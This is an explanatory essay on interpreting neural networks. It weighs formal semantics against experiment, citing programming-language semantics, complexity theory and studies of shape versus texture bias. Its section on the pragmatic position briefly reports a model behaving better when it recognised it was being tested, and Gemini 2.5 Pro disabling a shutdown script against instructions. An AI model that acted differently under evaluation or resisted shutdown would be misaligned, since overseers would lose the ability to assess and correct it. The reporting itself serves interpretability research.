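# Whether interpreting deep neural networks can rest on a principled semantics or must proceed by experiment

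## What is a semantics, and what would one do for a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small arithmetic units. Its builders use a program to adjust the numbers inside it, in tiny steps, until its outputs fit a large set of examples, rather than writing rules for the task themselves. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, play Go and write computer code. Anyone who has a copy of a network can read every number in it, but researchers differ on how to interpret them. Some proceed by experiment, forming a hypothesis about a network, deriving a prediction and testing it. Others first want a semantics, which is a theory that assigns meanings to a network's states and parts by rule, as logicians do for formulas and computer scientists do for programs.

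### Networks and training

A neuron, the basic unit, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice is max(0, z), which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a row of neurons that read the same inputs, and a deep network is a stack of layers, each of which reads the outputs of the layer before. With two layers the whole calculation is

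f(x) = W₂ · σ(W₁ · x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the list of input numbers, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are the constants and σ is the nonlinear function. Without σ the two layers would collapse into one weighted sum, and depth would add nothing.

Weights, which here include the constants, stay fixed after training. Activations are the numbers that the neurons produce as the network processes an input, so they vary with the input. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) uses "state" to mean the full list of a network's activations at a given moment.

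Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far an output is from the desired one, and the training program works out which direction to change each weight to lower the loss. Suppose a network has a single weight w and outputs w times its input. If w is 1, the input is 2 and the desired output is 6, then the output is 2 and the squared-error loss is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so increasing w lowers the loss. Increasing w by a tenth of the slope's size, to 2.6, raises the output to 5.2 and cuts the loss to 0.64. Large networks are trained the same way, but with billions of weights and many examples. The mapping from inputs to outputs that the trained network computes is its learned function. In ordinary training the loss depends only on outputs, so it doesn't require the activations in between to have any particular meaning,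 or any meaning at all.

### Syntax, semantics and proof

The syntax of a language settles which strings of symbols are well formed. Its semantics assigns meanings to those strings. Scott and Strachey (1971), in *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages*, introduced their approach to programming languages with the difference between numerals and numbers. The binary numeral 1101 is a string of four marks. The number thirteen is not a string of anything, and people can write it in many notations. Four equations connect the two:

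V⟦0⟧ = 0

V⟦1⟧ = 1

V⟦ν0⟧ = 2 × V⟦ν⟧

V⟦ν1⟧ = 2 × V⟦ν⟧ + 1

The brackets enclose marks, ν stands for any numeral already built, and the right-hand side contains numbers. We evaluate 1101 by starting with the leftmost digit and appending the others one at a time. The numeral 1 has the value 1, 11 has 3, 110 has 6, and 1101 has 13. The number 13 is the denotation of 1101, the mathematical object that the semantics assigns to it.

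According to Scott and Strachey, these equations make a new kind of question possible, even though they can look circular, or at least empty. Schoolchildren add numerals digit by digit, which is an operation on marks. Asking whether this procedure is correct makes sense only once we have defined what the marks denote. We can then prove that the numeral it produces always denotes the sum of the two numbers. For example, if two binary numerals both end in 1, the procedure writes 0 and carries 1. If a and b are the values of the numerals without their last digits, the result has the value 2 × (a + b + 1), which equals (2a + 1) + (2b + 1), the sum of the original numbers. The other cases go the same way, and induction on the length of the numerals covers all of them.

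Logic also uses interpretations. In propositional logic, an interpretation assigns true or false to each atomic sentence, and fixed rules extend the assignment to compounds. For example, "A and B" is true if both parts are true, and "A or B" is true if at least one is. An interpretation that makes every sentence in a given set true is a model of that set. Atomic sentences have no meaning of their own, so someone has to supply it, and nothing in a formula makes one interpretation of it more legitimate than another.

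Both examples are compositional, meaning that the meanings of the parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) illustrates the principle with the logician Gottlob Frege's treatment of sentences like "Caesar conquered Gaul". The names refer to a man and a place, "conquered" refers to a function from pairs of objects to truth values, and the sentence refers to the value of that function for that pair. Philosophers still argue about how far the principle holds for English, since context and a speaker's intentions seem to affect what sentences mean. The designers of a formal language can ensure that it holds. When a language is compositional, a few rules can cover an unlimited number of expressions, and a proof can proceed part by part.

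*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) showed how a semantics makes it possible to prove what a program does without running it. In Hoare's notation, P{Q}R means that if the assertion P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. One of his programs divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0, and as long as y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The equation x = r + y × q is true at the start, because q is 0 and r is x. It stays true because each round subtracts y from r and adds y to y × q. The loop stops only when r is smaller than y, so whenever the program finishes, q and r are the correct quotient and remainder, for every pair of numbers. (When y is 0 the program never finishes, and Hoare is explicit that P{Q}R does not guarantee termination.) He contrasted such proofs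 with the normal practice of programmers, who tried a program on a variety of cases and then believed that it would always work.

### One neuron, two meanings

Now take a neuron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and both weights equal to 1. It fires, meaning it outputs 1, when its inputs sum to at least 1. Otherwise it outputs 0.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 1 means true | If 1 means false |
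|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | false, true → true | true, false → false |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | true, false → true | false, true → false |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The neuron computes OR if 1 means true and AND if 1 means false, and its weights and threshold don't determine which reading is correct. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a similar electronic gate, which computes AND if the higher of two voltage ranges means true and OR if the lower one does. They require each voltage range to mean the same thing at the inputs and at the output, but the ambiguity is still common. An exception is a unit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, which computes negation on either reading.

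People who ask what a network is doing may want to know any of three things, and the neuron helps to keep them apart.

They may want to know which function it computes from pairs of digits to digits. The first three columns of the table answer this completely, and no reading can change that answer.

They may want to know the steps, which the table does not show. A different network could have an additional neuron h that fires only when the sum of the inputs reaches 2, and an output equal to input 1 plus input 2 minus h. Its outputs are again 0, 1, 1, 1, but it computes them by adding the inputs and subtracting the overlap.

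Or they may want to know what the internal states stand for, which a full account of the steps also does not determine. If 1 means true, h computes AND inside a network that computes OR, but if 1 means false, h computes OR and the network computes AND.

Philosophers disagree about how much depends on what the states represent. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Oron Shagrir imagines the same gate, with the neuron's table, in two devices that control an arm. In one device, high voltages at the inputs represent pressure on the left and right sides of the arm's grasping surface, a high output represents pressure on either side, and OR explains how the arm moves. In the other, low voltages represent pressure, a low output represents pressure on both sides, and AND explains the movement. Shagrir concludes that facts outside the gate settle which logical function it computes, and on his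 own view those facts concern what the voltages represent. Frances Egan, whose theory he was criticising, replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that specifying the gate's behaviour under each voltage leaves nothing indeterminate in its computational description. She accepts that external facts may support talk of representation, but regards such talk as a gloss that does not explain what the device does. They agree about the table but disagree about whether "it computes OR" states a further fact about the device.

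Cognitive scientists have a standard scheme for sorting such questions, which comes from the vision researcher David Marr. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, distinguished four nearly independent levels for describing the nervous system. The scheme in general use has three, and Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, apply it to trained networks. The level of computational theory describes the goal as a desired transformation of inputs into outputs. The level of representations and algorithms describes how the system represents inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns one into the other. The level of implementation describes the physical or software medium. For the neuron, the three descriptions might be "compute OR"; "let 1 stand for true, add, and compare with 1"; and a particular circuit or piece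 of code.

The three questions don't match Marr's levels exactly. The network's steps and the meanings of its states both fall on his middle level, so Davies and Khakzar split that level into algorithmic interpretation (which operations does the network perform?) and semantic interpretation (what do its internal states represent?). At the top level, a trained network's learned function is whatever the network actually does, which can differ from the transformation its builders wanted, and does so wherever the network makes a mistake.

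### The exact description that every network already has

A trained network already has a semantics by the standards of programming-language theory. It is a program made up of multiplications, additions and a simple nonlinear function. Scott and Strachey take the meaning of a command to be a function from machine states to machine states, and the meaning of two commands in sequence to be the composition of their functions. Layers compose in the same way, so composing their functions gives exactly the function the network has learned. Hoare's claim that all the properties of a program follow in principle from its text is as true of a network as of any other program.

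Few people seem satisfied with this. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that after training one can inspect every weight and operation. Yet nobody, they write, can say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights. Davies and Khakzar make a similar complaint in Marr's terms. Without some notion of interpretation, one can only call the lists of activations the representations and the pass from input to output the algorithm, which is true of any network, whatever it has learned.

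The proof of Hoare's division program depends on the equation x = r + y × q, which someone could write down because they knew what r and q were for. The correct result was also easy to state. For a network that detects cats, nobody has decided what a given neuron's activation is for, and nobody knows how to write the assertion R that describes a correct result, because no known formula over pixel values is true of pictures of cats and of nothing else. It is still possible to deduce conclusions from the weights, but we lack a vocabulary in which those conclusions would be useful.

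A neural network does not come with a grammar that marks off its meaningful parts. The constituents of a formal language are stipulated, but linguists who study a natural language have to look for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they use tests such as whether a string of words can move to the front of a sentence. ("The book fell, the boy believed" is acceptable English, which is some evidence that "the book fell" is a unit.) Trained networks are closer to natural languages in this respect. Davies and Khakzar note that networks spread features over several neurons, and that even in small toy models one neuron can represent several concepts. A semantics that assigned one meaning to each neuron, the most obvious candidate for a constituent, could therefore be rigorous and still assign meanings to the wrong parts.

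Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a more useful description might be an intermediate language in which a programmer could write a powerful image recogniser directly instead of training one, though they do not claim to have such a language.

### Two programmes

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal causal structure. A common description of the field, which Davies and Khakzar quote, likens it to reverse engineering a compiled program, which means recovering the program's logic from the machine code a compiler produced. Scott and Strachey warned, however, that compilation can obscure or lose the concepts of the original language, because machines merely manipulate bit patterns. A trained network differs further from this picture because no one ever wrote source code for what it has learned, so there may be no set of concepts to recover.

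Those who favour the experimental approach can accept this. They hypothesise that a network follows some procedure, or that an activation carries some information, and predict what will happen on chosen inputs or after a deliberate change to the network's internals. Researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate the inner workings of a language model completely, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) observes, and no neuroscientist can do that with a brain. The paper also calls mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", with a growing number of intriguing results but little agreement on an overarching framework or key concepts.

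D'Avila Garcez and Odense hold that deep learning lacks a semantics and that logic can provide one. Their central idea, set out in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (2022), is that each state of a network represents information about a set of interpretations of a logical system, much as the firing of the neuron above might represent that "A or B" is true. The mapping from states to interpretations must meet further conditions because, as d'Avila Garcez and Odense concede, every network would otherwise represent every possible body of logical knowledge.

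A mixed view is possible. One might think that a formal theory is needed to say what "this neuron computes OR" means, but that only tests can establish whether it is true of a neuron in an actual network. One might also start with experiments and expect the theory to come later, once there are enough reliable findings for it to organise.

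## Why might a network whose every weight is known still need experiments?

The weights of a trained network settle its output for every possible input, so anyone who proposes to run experiments on one has to say what a complete list of weights leaves out. Lillicrap and Kording answer that such a list is far too long for a person to understand, and they doubt that anyone can shorten it enough. Their argument has five steps:

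1. As far as we know, people understand a system only when they have a compact description of it.
2. Most of the information in a capable network comes from the data it learned from, and so from the world behind the data.
3. That world is full of peculiarities that do not compress.
4. A capable network therefore has no compact description that performs as well as the network does.
5. Its architecture, loss function and learning rule do have a compact description, because they fit into a few pages of code.

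Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules can never lose. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. Go has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ plausible games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options at each, and a rule that excluded half of them would still leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. Lillicrap and Kording think any short set of rules for Go would leave out a great deal that could still improve a player's game. People have long tried to distil Go into instructional books, mostly without success.

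Recognising objects also depends on facts about the world. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and one in a famous song is red. No general principle implies any of this, so a person or a network has to learn it. Engineers who shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cannot readily get them below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. People can't make sense of these smaller networks either.

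Lillicrap and Kording conclude from this that researchers should study how networks learn, rather than test them from the outside as psychologists test people. They likewise urge neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. By 2019 researchers were already looking for images that fool networks, visualising their units and removing units to see what changed, but Lillicrap and Kording thought that nobody familiar with this work would claim to understand AlphaGo or GPT-2 well. They allow that someone may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, or prove that nobody can.

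### Two kinds of compactness

A game can have a short winning strategy even if there are a vast number of ways to play it out. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If you write the sizes of the heaps in binary and always leave an even number of 1s in each column, you win, however many heaps there are and however large. The failure of the instructional books is therefore better evidence that Go has no short strategy than the number of possible games is.

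Go is also a problem for the claim that a network's information comes from an incompressible world. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without human games. The rules of Go, the training code and the starting value of the random-number generator are all short, and in principle they determine every weight of such a network. By the standards of information theory, the network is therefore highly compressible. But the only way to recover the network from this short description is to repeat the training, which explains none of its moves. We need a description that is both short and possible for a person to follow. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the related point that zip files are shorter than the originals but not obviously easier to understand.

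The argument is stronger for networks that learn from photographs or text, since nobody has a short program that generates the data. Even here, the world must be compressible to some extent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate structure with compressibility and hold that networks generalise to the extent that they pick up structure in their data. A network can memorise randomised data, but such data contains nothing to generalise from. If a network recognises cats in new photographs, it must be using something that pictures of cats have in common. It remains unclear how much of a network's ability comes from such regularities and how much from facts like those about balloons.

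A partial description might also be compact even if a complete one is not. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking individual atoms, and many neuroscientists hope for a similar description of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They accept that a simplified model could help to predict eye movements, but deny that a compact model could perform the brain's harder tasks.

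I think this denial is plausible but less damaging than it looks, because an explanation does not have to perform the task it explains. A short account of why a network misclassifies photographs taken at night could be correct and useful even if it could not classify any photographs itself. How much detail an explanation needs depends on what someone wants to do with it. Guaranteeing that a network will behave safely requires a finer description than making a rough adjustment to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and say that one can interpret a network only at a given level of precision, and only relative to some way of measuring precision.

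### A natural science of formal objects

If useful descriptions of networks exist but do not follow obviously from the weights, researchers have to look for them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a "strange science" for this reason. A network is a mathematical function, and mathematicians normally learn about functions by proving theorems, but interpretability researchers mostly make observations, propose conjectures and try to refute them, as biologists do. Unlike physicists, who use mathematics to describe what they have observed, they start with the mathematics and use observation to understand it.

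Researchers who can see every number in a network still can't directly read off the variables that matter, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call features. Features are generally not individual neurons, so researchers have to posit them and then test for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

The two authors think this search has a definite target. They regard a network's internal computation as already an implicit explanation of its behaviour, and a researcher's explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's. Agreement on outputs is a weaker requirement. For example, the network in the previous section computes OR by adding its two inputs and subtracting their overlap. An explanation that described it as checking whether the sum of its inputs is at least 1 would predict all four outputs correctly but be wrong about how the network works.

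This way of working still depends on theory. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its users hope that each entry will correspond to one concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that these users already assume that only a few features are active at a time and that each corresponds to a direction in activation space. If these assumptions are false, the tool may still produce a dictionary, but its entries won't be the network's features.

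The programme also rests on a bigger assumption, that a network's behaviour does not depend much on concepts no human could grasp, even with good explanations and plenty of time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts, and call the assumption that they matter little the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", and the weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define the class, and they acknowledge that they offer no argument for either form, but they argue that interpretability research cannot succeed unless at least the weak form is true.

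It is hard to know how confident to be in this principle. Researchers have worked out the algorithms of some very small networks, which shows that trained networks are not always alien, but large networks could be different. Lillicrap and Kording mention that perhaps only superhuman machines will ever understand such networks. A formal semantics depends on the principle as much as experiments do, because a theory could assign a meaning to every state by rule and still teach people little if those meanings involved alien concepts.

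### What complexity theory rules out

Computer scientists have asked more precisely how much computation it takes to answer particular questions about a network. The amount can be enormous, because simple units like those in the previous section can compute OR, AND and negation, so layers of them can compute any formula of propositional logic.

Asking whether any input makes such a network output 1 is the same as asking whether some assignment of true and false makes the formula true. Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem. Checking one input is quick, but a network with 100 binary input units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰. No known method avoids such rapid growth in work for every formula, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This belief, usually written P ≠ NP, is that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

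Some natural requests for an explanation are at least this hard. Suppose the network outputs 0 and we ask for the smallest number of input digits we would have to change to get a 1. We would also learn from a correct answer whether any input produces a 1, so a fast general method for this question would solve the satisfiability problem. For a single neuron, we can answer the question easily by working out how much flipping each digit would raise the weighted sum, then flipping the most helpful digits first until the sum reaches the threshold.

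In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló and colleagues (2020) defined one class of models as more interpretable than another if it takes less computation to answer questions about why a model gave a particular output. They proved that, if P ≠ NP, linear models and decision trees are more interpretable in this sense than neural networks. Another of their results suggests that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones.

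Computation is only one measure of interpretability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that whether linear models are easier to interpret depends on what "interpretable" means. A linear model may have thousands of inputs, too many for a person to work through, or inputs that engineers have processed so heavily that they have lost their intuitive meaning. Such a model would still do well on the test proposed by Barceló and colleagues.

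Other results concern the search for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular job. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) studies circuits of threshold neurons that fire or stay silent over time. One problem it proves PSPACE-hard is finding the smallest set of neurons that preserves the circuit's behaviour when we silence all the others. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit, and most computer scientists think they are harder than satisfiability. These neurons keep updating, so the result does not carry over directly to a network that processes its input in a single pass.

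In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) found that many versions of the circuit-finding problem are intractable for ordinary layered networks, though some more modest ones are tractable. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved that the circuit-understanding task they analysed is hard to solve, even approximately.

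These are worst-case results. They rule out a method that is both fast and correct for every network, but the networks people actually train may not be among the hard cases. My argument above used a network wired to encode a logical formula, and training on photographs may never produce anything like it. Engineers routinely solve very large satisfiability problems that come from real designs, even though the general problem remains hard. The same may be true of circuits, but we can't infer that from the theorems.

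The theorems do not favour experiments over formal theory either. A researcher who silences one set of neurons after another is also carrying out an algorithm, and a network with 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets. Experimenters can instead accept a circuit that may not be the smallest and test whether it predicts the network's behaviour on the inputs they care about.

### Is learning any easier to understand?

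In the last step of their argument, Lillicrap and Kording go from the short code that trains a network to an understanding of how it learns. Stein and Raidl (2026) give reasons to doubt this step in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. The training algorithm, the data and the initial weights together describe the learning process completely, but researchers who have all three often cannot predict how training will go.

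One reason is that training involves feedback. The change to each weight depends on the slope of the loss, which depends on the current values of the other weights, and every change alters the slopes for the next step. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers struggle to find a tractable theory of how individual weights develop in realistic networks. Training can also be very sensitive to its starting point. In one experiment they cite, an image-classification network learned when its initial weights came from one random distribution but failed to converge when they came from another that differed in a single parameter. In another study, altering one training image too slightly for people to see changed the trained network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

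Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing its sources would fundamentally change how networks learn. Lillicrap and Kording think the short description provides enough understanding if it lets engineers build new systems and adapt old ones, whereas Stein and Raidl want researchers to be able to anticipate, at least roughly, what a training run will do. By Stein and Raidl's standard, people who study learning also need experiments, so following Lillicrap and Kording's advice would only shift the experiments from the finished network to its training.

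Simon, Kunin and colleagues are more hopeful about mathematics. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), they argue that a theory of training is already emerging and propose to call it "learning mechanics". They agree that nothing about the process is hidden and that the difficulty lies in its complexity. Their theory would predict aggregate quantities, such as how a network's error falls as the network grows, instead of tracking every weight. It would aim to be accurate in typical cases rather than give guarantees for the worst one.

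One example from Simon and colleagues addresses the complaint that engineers have to guess their settings. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step of training, and under the usual conventions its best value changes with the network's width, the number of neurons in each layer. Theorists who studied infinitely wide networks worked out how to rescale the settings so that the best learning rate stays nearly constant as width changes. Engineers can now tune the learning rate on a small network and use the same value for a much larger one. Simon and colleagues concede that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well at realistic widths. Still, it is a counterexample to the view that nobody can anticipate the effects of such choices, though it concerns only one setting and does not address the sensitivity to individual training images.

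Simon and colleagues also give some reason to revisit the comparison with gases. Image-generating networks with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Networks trained on different tasks, or even one trained on images and another on text, often develop similar internal representations. If many details of a network make no difference to what it learns, a theory can leave them out. The evidence is not settled, because the apparent similarity of two representations depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

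Simon and colleagues acknowledge that even if this theory succeeds, it will not explain what a network's states mean. They expect mechanistic interpretability to deal with such questions, as biology deals with questions that physics leaves open, and they list a formal definition of "feature" among the unsolved problems. They expect the field to develop more like a science than a branch of mathematics, and they advise newcomers to run experiments often. They hope a mature theory will show whether the statistics of the data can explain a network's internal structure.

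### The pragmatic position

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which explains the change, recommends choosing a practical goal, finding a measurable task that tracks progress towards it and trying the simplest methods first. These tasks can test understanding. In one that the team cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues to discover it.

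The team's leading example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising a test and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. They did not need an account of the whole network, only a usable counterpart in the activations for one human concept, which is far less than even the weak form of Explanatory Optimism requires.

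The team's own experience with sparse autoencoders was less encouraging. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed a network's activations with only a few dictionary entries. The error shrank, but the team could not say what a smaller error meant, or how small it would have to be before anyone could rely on the dictionary. The team learned more from tests on concrete tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built from dictionary entries would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was largely false. It still regards sparse autoencoders as useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

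In some cases the team did not need to look inside the network. While working through a set of maths problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that the model could not both finish the problems and comply. When they changed the instructions to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

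Wiblin, introducing an interview with the team's leader, Neel Nanda, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised Nanda's view as that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is more cautious. The team cannot rule out that complete reverse engineering would work with more time and investment, and it wants some researchers to continue basic science, though its members disagree about how many. One reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, but expects too many researchers to choose it because they enjoy it.

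## What do experiments borrowed from psychology show?

Psychologists mostly cannot open the system they study. They choose what people see or hear, record how people respond, and work backwards. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed studying trained networks the same way. They reason that a network lowers its loss by picking up properties of its inputs that predict the right outputs. In an image, such a property is usually an intricate combination of pixel values, and looking at the activations rarely tells anyone what it is. Their method has four steps:

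1. Propose a property that the network may be using, such as the shape of the main object in a photograph.
2. Predict how the network will respond to particular inputs if it does use that property.
3. Build probe stimuli, which are inputs chosen so that rival hypotheses predict different outputs.
4. Run the network on the probe stimuli and check the predictions.

People have to be able to judge the property, as they can judge whether two objects have the same shape, but nobody has to write a program that computes it. This avoids one obstacle to proving things about a cat detector, which is that no one can define a cat in terms of pixels.

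J. Eric T. Taylor and Graham Taylor (2021) named this kind of research in *Artificial Cognition*. They argue that work on explaining AI systems neglects controlled experiments, and that psychologists have 150 years of practice running them on another black box, the mind.

### Shape against colour

Ritter and colleagues took their hypothesis from research on children. A child who learns a new word for an object tends to apply it to other things of the same shape, rather than the same colour, texture or size. A new word could have many possible meanings, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine illustrated with the invented word "gavagai", and this shape bias rules out many of them.

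The main network in the study was Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Each test used three photographs:

- a probe object;
- a shape match, with the same shape as the probe but a different colour;
- a colour match, with the same colour but a different shape.

The researchers gave the two matches different labels and asked which label the probe should get. To find out, they ran all three images through Inception and recorded the activations in the last layer before the output. If h(x) is the list of activations for image x, and d is the distance between two lists, the probe gets the shape match's label whenever

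d(h(probe), h(shape match)) < d(h(probe), h(colour match))

and the colour match's label otherwise. The shape bias is the proportion of probes that get the shape match's label. A network with no preference would score 0.5.

One set of stimuli came from the psychologist Linda Smith, whose laboratory had used the objects in experiments with people. It had ten triples, each photographed against five backgrounds. A member of Ritter's team put together another 30 triples from Google Image Search in about two days, choosing objects that were unlikely to be in ImageNet. In one triple, the probe was a silver tuning fork, the shape match a black tuning fork and the colour match a silver guitar capo.

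Inception's shape bias was 0.68 on the psychologists' stimuli (34 of 50 triples) and 0.97 on the web images (29 of 30). Ritter and colleagues attributed the gap to more varied backgrounds in Smith's photographs and more varied objects in the web images. They also tested a Matching Network, a system designed to learn a category from a single example, using Inception's activations as its input. Its shape bias was 0.70 on the first set and 1.0 on the second. Each of 45 such systems had about the same bias as the copy of Inception that supplied its input, so a bias in one component can pass unnoticed into whatever engineers build on it. Anyone using these networks to sort fruit, which often differs more in colour than in shape, would have reason to be careful.

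Ritter and colleagues then compared 15 copies of Inception that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights. All 15 reached nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet. Their shape bias on Smith's stimuli averaged 0.628, with a standard deviation of 0.049, and was almost uncorrelated with accuracy. It also rose and fell considerably during a single training run. Ritter and colleagues took this to mean that otherwise identical networks converge on qualitatively different solutions. Barrett and Ritter (2017) added in a summary for general readers, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks using Cognitive Psychology*, that researchers need a large sample of trained networks, just as psychologists do not draw conclusions from a single subject.

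That advice is sound, but the evidence for qualitatively different solutions is weaker than it seems. On a test with 50 triples, a standard deviation of 0.049 is about two and a half triples. The 15 networks could vary that much even if they all had the same general tendency and differed only on a few borderline triples.

### Shape against texture

The triples set shape against colour, but Barrett and Ritter described the result as a bias towards shape "rather than colour or texture", and texture turned out to matter a great deal.

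Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Inception is a CNN. Many researchers believed that CNNs recognise objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. There were also signs that surface texture, such as fur, might be enough. For example, CNNs could still classify images whose overall layout had been destroyed if the texture survived.

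Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture from photographs by turning them into black silhouettes or line drawings. The networks did much worse on these images than people did. They may have relied on texture, or they may have struggled because they had never seen a silhouette during training. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers needed images that looked more like photographs.

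Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture belonged to different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose from 16 categories. Four CNNs classified the same images. All four had classified the source pictures correctly, so a network's failure to choose the shape could not be explained simply by an inability to recognize the object.

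When people named either the shape or the texture category, they named the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. GoogLeNet belongs to the same Inception family as the network that had shown a shape bias a year earlier. The results are compatible because a network can group objects by shape when the alternative is colour and by texture when the alternative is shape.

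The texture bias depended on the training images, not only on the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A new ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. They also tested networks that use only small patches of an image, 9 by 9 pixels, and ignore how the patches are arranged. On ordinary ImageNet, the correct category was among such a network's top five predictions 70% of the time, but only 10% of the time when it was trained and tested on the repainted images. A network evidently has little need to learn overall shape to classify ordinary ImageNet images.

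### Taking one cue away

For several years, "CNNs are biased towards texture" was close to a textbook fact. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that this claim rests on flawed images and the wrong question. They object that the borrowed textures in the experiment also carried colour and pieces of shape, such as parts of an outline. They also object that style transfer painted the texture over the background as well as the object, so texture covered more of the image than shape did. Finally, they note that human participants answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

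Their larger point is that a conflict between two cues shows which one the network follows, but not how much it needs either. A network that follows one cue when the two conflict might still classify images correctly without it. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They disrupted overall shape by cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with an edge-preserving smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, this time with written category names instead of icons.

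| Accuracy kept | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when images had little texture, but only 28% when the researchers scrambled local shape. Better training more than doubled the 28% figure without changing the architecture. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, performed close to people in every test.

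Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and mainly depend on local shape. Their results support the claim about dependence, but they don't show that the earlier conflict result was wrong, because a strong preference can exist with little dependence, as it does for the driver in the example. The manipulations are also imperfect, as they acknowledge. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling creates artificial edges between blocks. Some modern training recipes also blank out parts of images, which may prepare a network for this kind of damage.

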